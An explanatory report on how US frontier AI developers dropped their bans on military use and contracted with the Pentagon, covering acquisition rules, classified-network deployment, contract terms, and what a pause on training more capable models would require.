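# How US Frontier AI Developers Became Part of National Defense, and What That Means for Pausing AI

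## The developers, the Pentagon and what a pause would mean

A handful of American companies train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the best known of them, banned all military use of its models until January 2024, and Google promised in 2018 to keep its AI out of weapons. Both now have agreements to put their models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Over roughly the same period, support grew for the view that companies should slow or halt the development of more capable models until someone knows how to keep them under control. In September 2026 the heads of the main developers backed a coordinated slowdown, and President Trump refused it. People disagree about whether the companies' military ties make a decision to slow down harder to reach. This section gives background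 on the companies, how the Pentagon buys from them, and what a pause would stop.

### Who trains frontier models, and why the Pentagon doesn't

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. One California law, as the National Law Review summarizes it, defines one as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In practice, there are few frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a data set from a research group that tracks the industry, covers five: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta Superintelligence Labs, and xAI (Grok), which has been part of Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026.

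Computing power, or "compute", is largely what separates these five from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, at the end of 2025. For xAI, probably the smallest of the five, the estimate was about 600,000. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

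The Pentagon spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so it could in principle find money on this scale, but it would also need the machines. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer capacity rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The Pentagon could rent hardware, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, since they own very little of what they use. People and know-how are harder to acquire this way. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies technology and security, counts talent and data alongside compute among the inputs that large technology companies control.

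Developing the know-how also takes most of the money. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A latecomer who already knew what worked could skip much of this spending, which is the best reason to think that a government model would cost less than the developers' budgets suggest. But most of the people who know what works are employed by the developers.

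A commentary in Fortune (2026) still argued for government-led development, or for open-weight models designed for defense. (A model's "weights" are the numbers it has learned in training; if they are open, anyone can download and run the model.) In October 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. That would be good enough for many jobs, but the model comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) describes a few startups, run or financed by veterans, that are building smaller military models. They promise AI that has some knowledge of war, doesn't present guesses as fact, and keeps working when an enemy cuts the connection. General-purpose models fall short in these areas, but fixing that is a different job from matching the frontier. The Pentagon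 could probably field a decent model of its own, but it would find it harder to keep up with companies that triple their compute budgets in a year.

The Pentagon does not get the model itself when it buys access. *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that an Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, a defense technology outlet, that the company does not share its models' weights. Under that arrangement, the Pentagon depends on the developer for each new version.

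### How the Pentagon buys AI

The Pentagon deals with the developers through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which it set up in 2022 to pull together its scattered AI projects. At first the office's head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office down a level, under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion. It quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the office's predecessor, who thought the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. It also quotes supporters, who saw a way to get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. The research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, has since done much of the Pentagon's public talking about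 the developers.

In 2025 the CDAO made separate deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's is an "other transaction agreement". Ordinary federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which has standard terms, but in an other transaction agreement the two sides negotiate their own from scratch. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and later extended them to the whole department. They are meant to attract companies that would otherwise stay away because of slow awards, special accounting systems or worries about their intellectual property.

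The drawback is weaker oversight. These agreements are exempt from many of the rules on competition, publication and pricing, and losing bidders have fewer places to complain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Even so, Pentagon commitments under them grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. (OpenAI plans to spend nearly three times the 2024 figure on compute in 2026.) In March 2025 the secretary of defense made them the default for software acquisition programs, and in April the president ordered the Pentagon to prefer them. The push to use them more widely was continuing a year later, according to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026).

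Two details of the law bear on a pause. First, if the Pentagon chose a company competitively for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, it can give that company the follow-on production work without a new competition, so a small trial can easily become a lasting supply relationship. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the Pentagon doesn't systematically track the standard production contracts that grow out of prototypes, GAO found. Second, if a prototype exceeds $500 million or follow-on production exceeds $100 million, Pentagon leaders must declare in writing that the work is "essential to meet critical national security objectives" and inform Congress. If a developer's work for the Pentagon grew past those limits this way, opponents of a pause could cite an official finding that the work is essential.

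The headline numbers can mislead because a contract's ceiling is the most the government may end up paying, while the amount "obligated" is what it has legally committed so far. OpenAI's agreement had a stated value of $200,000,000, of which the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or one percent, at signing, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). OpenAI described the deal as having a "$200 million ceiling". According to the contract tracker HigherGov, the obligated total was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, although the Pentagon had extended the end date to June 2027.

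Even the full ceiling was only 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The tracker's figure covers one agreement, and the Pentagon may well pay for OpenAI's models through other routes, such as cloud providers. Still, the small amount of Pentagon money in the best-documented case is evidence against the view that the developers depend on it.

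### Classified networks

The Pentagon sorts the cloud systems that hold its data by "impact level". Level 2 is for information cleared for public release, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information classified as secret (Rice, *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, 2018). The Pentagon merged Levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them. "Level 7" is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. GenAI.mil, the portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, is secure but unclassified. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent SpaceX, to put their AI on Level 6 and 7 networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026).

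At Level 6, running a model on a secret network requires hardware in a cleared facility, physically separate from unclassified systems, and operators who are US citizens with secret clearances. AI developers mostly lacked these facilities and staff, so they worked through companies that had them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was one of the few large language models approved for the classified networks until early 2026, and that it gained access through a 2024 deal with the data company Palantir, which ran the secure software, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the underlying cloud.

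All this makes models slow to replace. In March 2026, the Pentagon wanted to drop Anthropic, but its chief AI officer said even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### Project Maven and the restraint of 2018

The developers' earlier reluctance began at Google, which had built AI for the Pentagon to analyze drone footage under a program named Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) recounts that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, on June 7, it published a set of AI principles.

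In them, Google ruled out weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the same document, the company promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, so its commitment was narrower than the withdrawal from military work that people often remember. The weapons clause covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and it isn't clear that it would have covered software for sorting drone footage.

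OpenAI's usage policies were blunter, prohibiting "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until January 10, 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The ban's practical effect is less clear, because in 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

So the restraint in 2023 consisted of company policies, which no statute backed and each company could change at any time. Maven continued with other suppliers after Google left, and by 2026 it included Claude.

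### What a pause would stop

A pause is a halt in training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of developing them. Neither would shut down existing models. Training produces a set of weights, and once these are on a server, the model can run for as long as someone supplies power and chips. A copy of Claude or ChatGPT on a military network would therefore keep working during a pause.

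People who talk about AI and defense often confuse losing access to a current model with pausing the training of new ones. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), the official describes the fear of losing access to a model already in use. A pause on training would not cut off that access, but it would deprive the military of later, better models. That matters a good deal if a rival keeps improving its own models, and much less if the rival stops too.

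The two kinds of activity are fairly distinct in the companies' own budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for running models for users. A pause would affect only the first half, and how much of it would depend on how the pause was drafted. If the pause covered only final training runs, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, most experiments could continue, and the companies might be ready to make a large jump in capability when it ended. Covering the experiments too would require inspecting far more activity, much of it hard to distinguish from ordinary research.

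Existing models also need security fixes and adjustments for particular users, and a sensible agreement would allow those. Developers could probably also keep building software around existing models during a pause, which can make the models more useful without any new training. For example, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the OpenAI project would prototype "agentic workflows", meaning semi-autonomous assistants that carry out routine tasks.

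### Who would have to agree

One company can pause without any government's agreement if its leadership decides to and its investors are patient enough. For Google DeepMind and xAI, the decision would rest with a parent company that has other businesses to consider. The drawback of a unilateral pause is that the other four developers would keep going, and customers, including the Pentagon, could move to them.

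A coordinated domestic pause would need at least the five companies on Epoch AI's list. They can't simply agree to one among themselves, because US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. They would want at least the government's approval, and a binding pause would require an act of Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Even these five might not be enough. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest is already committed or unsuitable, but another company could in principle assemble enough chips to continue the work the five had paused, which is a reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

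An international pause would need at least the United States and China to take part, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A looser political agreement needs only the president's, so the next president could easily drop it. In either case, the military and intelligence agencies would advise on whether to sign and would probably do much of the checking.

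The Pentagon has no formal vote in any of these versions of a pause. It can influence the president on a domestic or international pause, and as a customer it can pressure a company that is considering pausing alone. Defense ties could matter here in two separate ways. They could increase the losses from a pause, because a company would forfeit revenue or the armed forces would forgo improvements they had planned around. They could also give new people a say, such as an official who can threaten a contract or a congressional committee that now regards a company's next model as a defense program. The second effect can occur without the first. Losing a $2 million commitment would hardly matter to a company with a $50 billion compute budget, but the relationship behind it might still give new people a say in the decision.

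## How the developers dropped their bans on military use

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military use between January 2024 and February 2025. Developers usually set such limits in an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept along with a model's license or terms of service. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found that only seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had explicit rules on weapons.

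xAI seems never to have had a military ban to drop. Klyman lists its Grok-1 model among those released with no acceptable use policy at all. Anyone could download Grok-1, and the license didn't restrict what they did with it, so an army could use it as freely as a student could.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

On January 10, 2024, OpenAI published a rewritten usage policy that no longer banned "military and warfare" uses. The old policy had listed them as an example of "activity that has high risk of physical harm". The new one prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, The Intercept reported.

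OpenAI didn't announce that it had dropped the ban. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 edit only as making the policies "clearer" and adding "more service-specific guidance". *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, describes existing restrictions that OpenAI had rephrased and sorted into new lists, but doesn't mention the military either.

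OpenAI's spokesperson Niko Felix gave The Intercept two reasons for the change. OpenAI wanted a few universal principles that people could remember, and it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. In a fuller statement in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, it said it was unclear whether its old ban on "military" use allowed this work. That complaint is fair, because the old wording, read literally, would have stopped OpenAI from helping to fix bugs in civilian software if the Pentagon was paying. But OpenAI could have added an exception for cybersecurity instead of removing the whole ban.

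Felix said the new rules still banned everyone, including the military, from using OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons or to injure people. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought the new policy emphasized legality more than safety, and pointed out that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, expected the narrower word "weapons" to allow work on the systems around a weapon, such as command and control.

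If anything, Suchman's prediction was too cautious. In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its national security work that do not categorically exclude "offensive and defensive military operations". Under these principles, OpenAI gives requests for help with choosing targets "heightened scrutiny" but may approve them. In two and a half years, OpenAI went from a ban on all military use to a policy that allows it to support an attack.

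### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic kept its public rules but wrote exceptions to them. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The agencies still had to follow its other rules, including those against disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons. The exceptions covered only models at "AI Safety Level 2", a low level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be, so the company would have to decide again whether to extend them to more capable models.

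This was a much narrower change than OpenAI's, and Anthropic announced it openly. But Anthropic also gave itself general power to make more exceptions. Its policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, notes that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted.

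Meta did something similar with Llama, its family of open-weight models. Meta's rules prohibited using Llama for military, warfare, nuclear or espionage purposes, according to Mobile World Live. In November 2024, Meta opened the models to US defense and national security agencies and about 14 of their suppliers, including the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, made the company's case in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Some of the uses Clegg listed were mundane, such as Oracle's work on summarizing aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI was adapting Llama for the more clearly military purpose of "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

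Clegg mainly argued that the world will settle on an open-source standard for AI, as it did with Linux and Android, and that the standard should be American. Another argument for the change, which Clegg didn't make, is that Meta's ban would have kept out American defense contractors while doing little to stop a foreign army that had downloaded the weights. A developer that gives away its weights has few ways to see what people do with them, as Klyman points out, and its license may not hold up in court, though companies with cautious lawyers probably obey it anyway.

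### The first partnerships

Anthropic's exceptions led to a defense deal within five months. On November 7, 2024, in the same week as Meta's announcement, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services said they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists the companies' intended uses, such as processing large amounts of complex data quickly and identifying patterns and trends. Palantir described the purpose in its press release title as "Intelligence and Defense Operations", which sounds broader than the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic's June exceptions covered.

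OpenAI's first big defense partnership followed in December 2024, with Anduril, which makes drones and other military systems. The two companies planned to use OpenAI's models to help defenses detect, assess and respond to hostile drones, which OpenAI presented as a way to protect American personnel. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had stated that its policies prohibited anyone from using its technology "to harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". Shooting down a drone destroys property, and most people would call a system that does it a weapon. Few people would object to soldiers defending themselves against drones, but the deal showed how much room OpenAI had to interpret its own rule.

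### Google removes its list

Google's pledge was the oldest and most specific of the group. On February 4, 2025, it published new principles that left out the section "AI applications we will not pursue", which had contained its 2018 promises on weapons and surveillance. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, confirmed the removal by comparing the page with earlier screenshots.

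Google's *Responsible AI* replaces the list with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", a phrase from its 2018 principles, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google had already applied this test in 2018 to technologies that might cause overall harm, while ruling out weapons whatever the benefits. The 2025 principles allow Google to apply the test to weapons projects too.

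The post's reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could follow, and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". None of these explains well why Google had to drop the weapons clause in particular. The competition claim comes closest, since a company that refuses weapons work is less useful to a government in a military rivalry.

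### From public rules to private terms

OpenAI went through the most stages of the four companies. It started with a flat ban, replaced it with a general rule against harm, began approving national security projects one at a time, and finally negotiated limits in its Pentagon contract. Anthropic and Meta skipped the general rule and went straight to exceptions. Google replaced its ban with a balancing test. In each case, readers of the company's public policy can no longer tell what the military may do with its models.

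OpenAI's current policy, in effect since November 20, 2026, prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", which looks stricter than the January 2024 version. It also prohibits national security and intelligence work "without our review and approval". But OpenAI reserves the right to grant partners exceptions case by case, under written terms that apply only to that partner and that use. The weapons ban therefore applies to ordinary customers, but what the Pentagon may do depends on its contract.

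Klyman noted in 2024 that commercial users of a model with no public restrictions may still have agreed to restrictions in private contracts, so regulators and the public could wrongly believe that its use is unrestricted. With government customers, people may make the opposite mistake and believe that a restriction applies when the developer has waived it.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces some of the contract language, and the company's July 2026 principles commit it to refusing mass domestic surveillance and decisions to use force without appropriate human judgment. But The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only "snippets" of the contract, so outsiders could not check its claims about the rest. The principles have a similar gap. OpenAI expects its decisions on individual projects to build up into a body of "case law", but it promises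 only to share those precedents with "the company". Unless OpenAI also publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether it treats similar projects alike, as they can with published court decisions.

### The arguments for and against

The companies' most common argument is that democracies should lead in AI. In October 2024 OpenAI said it wanted democracies to be "guided by values like freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights". Google used almost the same sentence four months later, with "equality" in place of "fairness". In its 2026 principles, OpenAI warned that the balance of power could shift against democracy if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI and the United States and its allies are denied it. This is a good reason for some company to supply the Pentagon, but a weaker reason for any particular company to do so, because the Pentagon can buy from the others. The case for a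 ban by one company is also weaker for that reason, since the ban mostly affects which company gets the work.

The companies also pointed to defensive uses. OpenAI's early examples were all defensive: protecting networks, translating, improving logistics, and reducing harm to civilians. People who oppose military AI in general might still accept these uses, and a ban that blocks them prevents real benefits. But in its 2026 principles, OpenAI rejected a categorical line between offense and defense, arguing that one capability can serve either purpose. That's often true, but it was also true in 2024, when OpenAI used defensive examples to explain why it had changed its rules.

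A third argument is about who should set the rules for military AI. OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted to help set norms, which a company can do more easily as a supplier than as an outsider. By 2026 it put more weight on democratic legitimacy, arguing that elected governments should decide how to use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) also backed legislation on the riskiest military uses. The appeal to democratic legitimacy is probably the companies' best argument, because nobody elected them and their bans did amount to private policy on national defense. But it depends on legislators and the public being able to see what the government is doing, and the move to private contracts makes that harder.

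Critics most often complain that the new policies are vague. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that OpenAI's 2024 wording raised questions about how the company meant to enforce its policy. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accused Google of breaking a promise and replacing it with language loose enough to allow weapons and surveillance work. The companies' later conduct mostly supports these critics. OpenAI's general rule against harm did not prevent a drone defense deal within a year, or case-by-case approval of offensive operations within three years.

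The critics also suspect a commercial motive. Suchman and West pointed to Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resells its tools. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, linked Meta's decision to its business interest in keeping open models in favor. Fortune (2025) noted that Google changed its principles just weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The change of president may help explain Google's decision, but not those of the other three companies, which all moved while Joe Biden was president. Immediate Pentagon revenue doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI's first agreement brought in so little money. The evidence better fits a wish for good standing in Washington and for a share of a government market that might grow, but this is an inference, since no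 company has given it as a reason.

Another worry is that each change made the next one easier. The order of events is consistent with this. OpenAI faced the criticism first, and by the time Google acted, its three rivals had already loosened their limits and it could reuse OpenAI's justification nearly word for word. But the four companies faced the same customer and the same rivals, so they might well have moved in the same direction without copying one another.

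### Staff protests

In 2018, protest worked. Google gave up Project Maven after its staff revolted, and EPIC traces the weapons pledge to the same outcry.

Protests over the later changes were smaller and achieved less. In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations, Time magazine reported that August. Google kept the contracts, and nine months after the letter it dropped the weapons pledge. OpenAI went ahead with the Anduril partnership, although some employees had questioned it on internal message boards in December 2024 and asked for more openness about it, according to the Washington Post.

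Pressure has still had some effect on the details. After widespread criticism of its Pentagon agreement in March 2026, OpenAI negotiated extra language on domestic surveillance within days. It also held listening sessions for staff across the company while writing its July 2026 principles. Employees who wanted OpenAI out of offensive military work didn't get that, though they may have influenced the conditions. One likely reason for the difference from 2018 is that Google's staff were asking it to give up a single contract at a time when few rivals had comparable work. By late 2024, a company that withdrew would have left the work to several direct competitors.

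### How well voluntary restraint held

The bans in acceptable use policies were easy to remove because such a policy binds the customer, and the developer can waive it. Google's pledge covered Google's own conduct, but it was also easy to remove because it gave no outsider a right to enforce it. A later copy of the pledge, Google's *AI Principles*, included the warning that "this list may evolve". None of the four companies faced an obvious penalty for changing its rules.

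It's also unclear how much some of the bans restrained the developers. In 2023 the developers had little access to classified networks and the Pentagon was only starting to explore language models, so OpenAI lost few sales by banning military use. The best evidence that a voluntary limit can survive real pressure comes from Google, which gave up Maven and kept its weapons pledge for more than six and a half years. Anthropic later kept two limits in a dispute with the Pentagon, though it lost a lot by doing so.

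Moving limits into contracts may make some of them last longer, because a company can edit its website alone but needs the other party's agreement to change a signed contract. However, the other party is the customer the limits are meant to restrain, and the two can agree to relax a term without telling anyone else.

A promise to slow down AI development would face the same difficulty if it rested only on company policy, and companies would give up far more by keeping it than they did by turning away military customers in 2023. But each developer adopted its military limits alone and stood to lose business to rivals by keeping them. A coordinated slowdown would bind the rivals too, which would remove much of the competitive pressure as long as each company could check that the others were complying.

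## What the Pentagon's contracts with the developers contain

The developers now settle many of their limits on military use in contracts, and the public can read very little of them. Until September 2026, outsiders knew the Pentagon's agreements with the developers mainly from press releases and a few clauses that OpenAI had chosen to publish. That month, The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. The government had blacked out much of the text. The rest describes a closer relationship than the sale of software, in which the companies advise the Pentagon on AI strategy and the Pentagon can brief them on military threats.

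### The prototype agreements

The CDAO announced its prototype agreement with OpenAI on June 16, 2025, and matching ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. All four are other transaction agreements. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) values each July award at $200 million and gives all three the same purpose, to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means back-office work. The notice lists one recipient as AIQ Phase LLC, which appears to be xAI's contracting company, since the CDAO (2025) announced an award to xAI on the same day with the same ceiling.

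The official notices gave July 2026 as the expected end of the work, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, and the Pentagon later extended OpenAI's to June 2027. Perhaps each agreement had one firm year and an optional second, but neither side has explained the difference. HigherGov, a contract tracker, lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded, so OpenAI could get follow-on production work without a new competition if its prototype succeeds.

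### The ceiling and the money

HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement at about $2 million because it counts what the Pentagon has obligated, not the $200 million ceiling. The Department of War notice from July 2025 shows that the Pentagon obligated exactly the same amount to each of the other three companies, so it initially committed just under $8 million in total, against combined ceilings of $800 million. To reach those ceilings, it would have to exercise every option in the four agreements, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* points out. (An option is extra work that the Pentagon may order but doesn't have to.)

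Between the award and the end of March 2026, the agreement's value in HigherGov's record rose by one dollar. By then OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks. Either that work had brought OpenAI no new money under this agreement, or the public record doesn't show the money.

The public record is patchy. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that other transaction agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site, and that the database that does list them now requires an account. This helps explain why hardly anyone noticed a $3.5 million agreement for OpenAI to train US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare arm. HigherGov dates the agreement to October 2025. It brought OpenAI about 75 percent more than the Pentagon had committed under the company's much better-known $200 million agreement.

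These sums are tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, even with the Cyber Command money. If the agreements tie the developers to the Pentagon, they probably do so through what the two sides exchange besides money.

### What each side gives

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The companies provide their best models and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. They also brief officials on how well their models perform, how customers use them and where they expect the technology to go next. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies also join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which are game-like simulations of real situations.

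In return, the Pentagon may give the companies data sets for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. Under the contracts, the briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies". So the Pentagon can tell developers about threats partly to influence what they build and when they release it, and a decision to pause is a decision about both. An executive who attended these briefings might see a pause as more dangerous, or might learn that rivals are further behind than the public debate suggests. The Intercept did not report who has attended a briefing or what they heard.

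The companies must also provide the Pentagon with "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers that their coming models might pose. The reason given in the contracts is that developers can see the next wave of AI coming and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy change and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She thinks their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have emphasized risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She wants independent assessments instead. In an earlier interview on the AI Now Institute's site, she warned that experimental and prototype contracts might not require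 any testing or risk assessment.

The developers have a conflict of interest, but nobody else knows as much about their unreleased models, so an independent assessor would still need their help. The forecasts could also give defense officials a reason to go faster, such as an arms race, or a reason to slow down, such as the risk that companies may lose control of their models.

Some of this was public in 2025, when Anthropic announced that its work would include risk forecasting, exchanges of technical insights, and prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Pentagon data. The documents show that all four companies agreed to much the same exchange, which included advice on strategy. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of how far the collaboration went. Goodfriend also described engineers as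 building systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language that The Intercept quotes is milder, and names intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Work in those areas could well include targeting, but it could also include other uses, such as driverless supply trucks.

### OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026

Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to expand the agreements so that it could use the models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without explicit limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed an amendment on February 27. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

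Under the amendment, OpenAI places engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its models. They can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyberspace. OpenAI presents its engineers as a safeguard because they can see how the military uses the models. The engineers also make the models more useful, and a command with OpenAI staff will probably find it harder to change supplier.

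The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. OpenAI may have negotiated more oversight than either company, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, so it's too early to compare the three.

OpenAI published part of the amendment the next day and said it protected three "red lines", which bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for making high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

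The published clauses are weaker than this summary. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". They bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so they do not prevent it from directing a weapon that falls outside those requirements. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where law or policy already requires human approval. In June 2025, by contrast, OpenAI said that all uses under its prototype agreement must be consistent with its own usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025).

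OpenAI relies at least as heavily on technical limits. It runs the models only on cloud servers, not on devices in the field, and it controls the "safety stack", the layers of protection around the model. These layers include classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses and that OpenAI can update. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told staff just before the deal that the government was willing to let OpenAI build this stack itself. Keeping the model in the cloud makes it poorly suited to piloting a drone that has lost its connection. The cloud restriction does less to stop someone from sending the model's output to a weapon over a working network, so OpenAI depends on its classifiers and staff in those cases.

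After a backlash, OpenAI announced additional contract language on March 2. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", which rules out deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the models without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the surveillance language but hadn't formally signed it.

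Poulson points out that OpenAI had an active agreement with Cyber Command when it made its announcement about the NSA. The agreement is compatible with the announcement because Cyber Command isn't an intelligence agency. But the same officer has led both organizations at once, and readers can infer little about OpenAI's work with Cyber Command from a promise about the NSA.

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon would set up a working group of leaders from the developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff. The group would give the developers a standing channel to defense officials that doesn't depend on any one contract.

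### Who decides what is lawful

Critics argue that OpenAI's deal still permits anything the government deems legal, and *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) makes this argument most carefully. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's contract instead defines similar limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon is the first to interpret both whenever it uses the model. OpenAI can object, but any formal dispute would probably end months or years after the disputed use.

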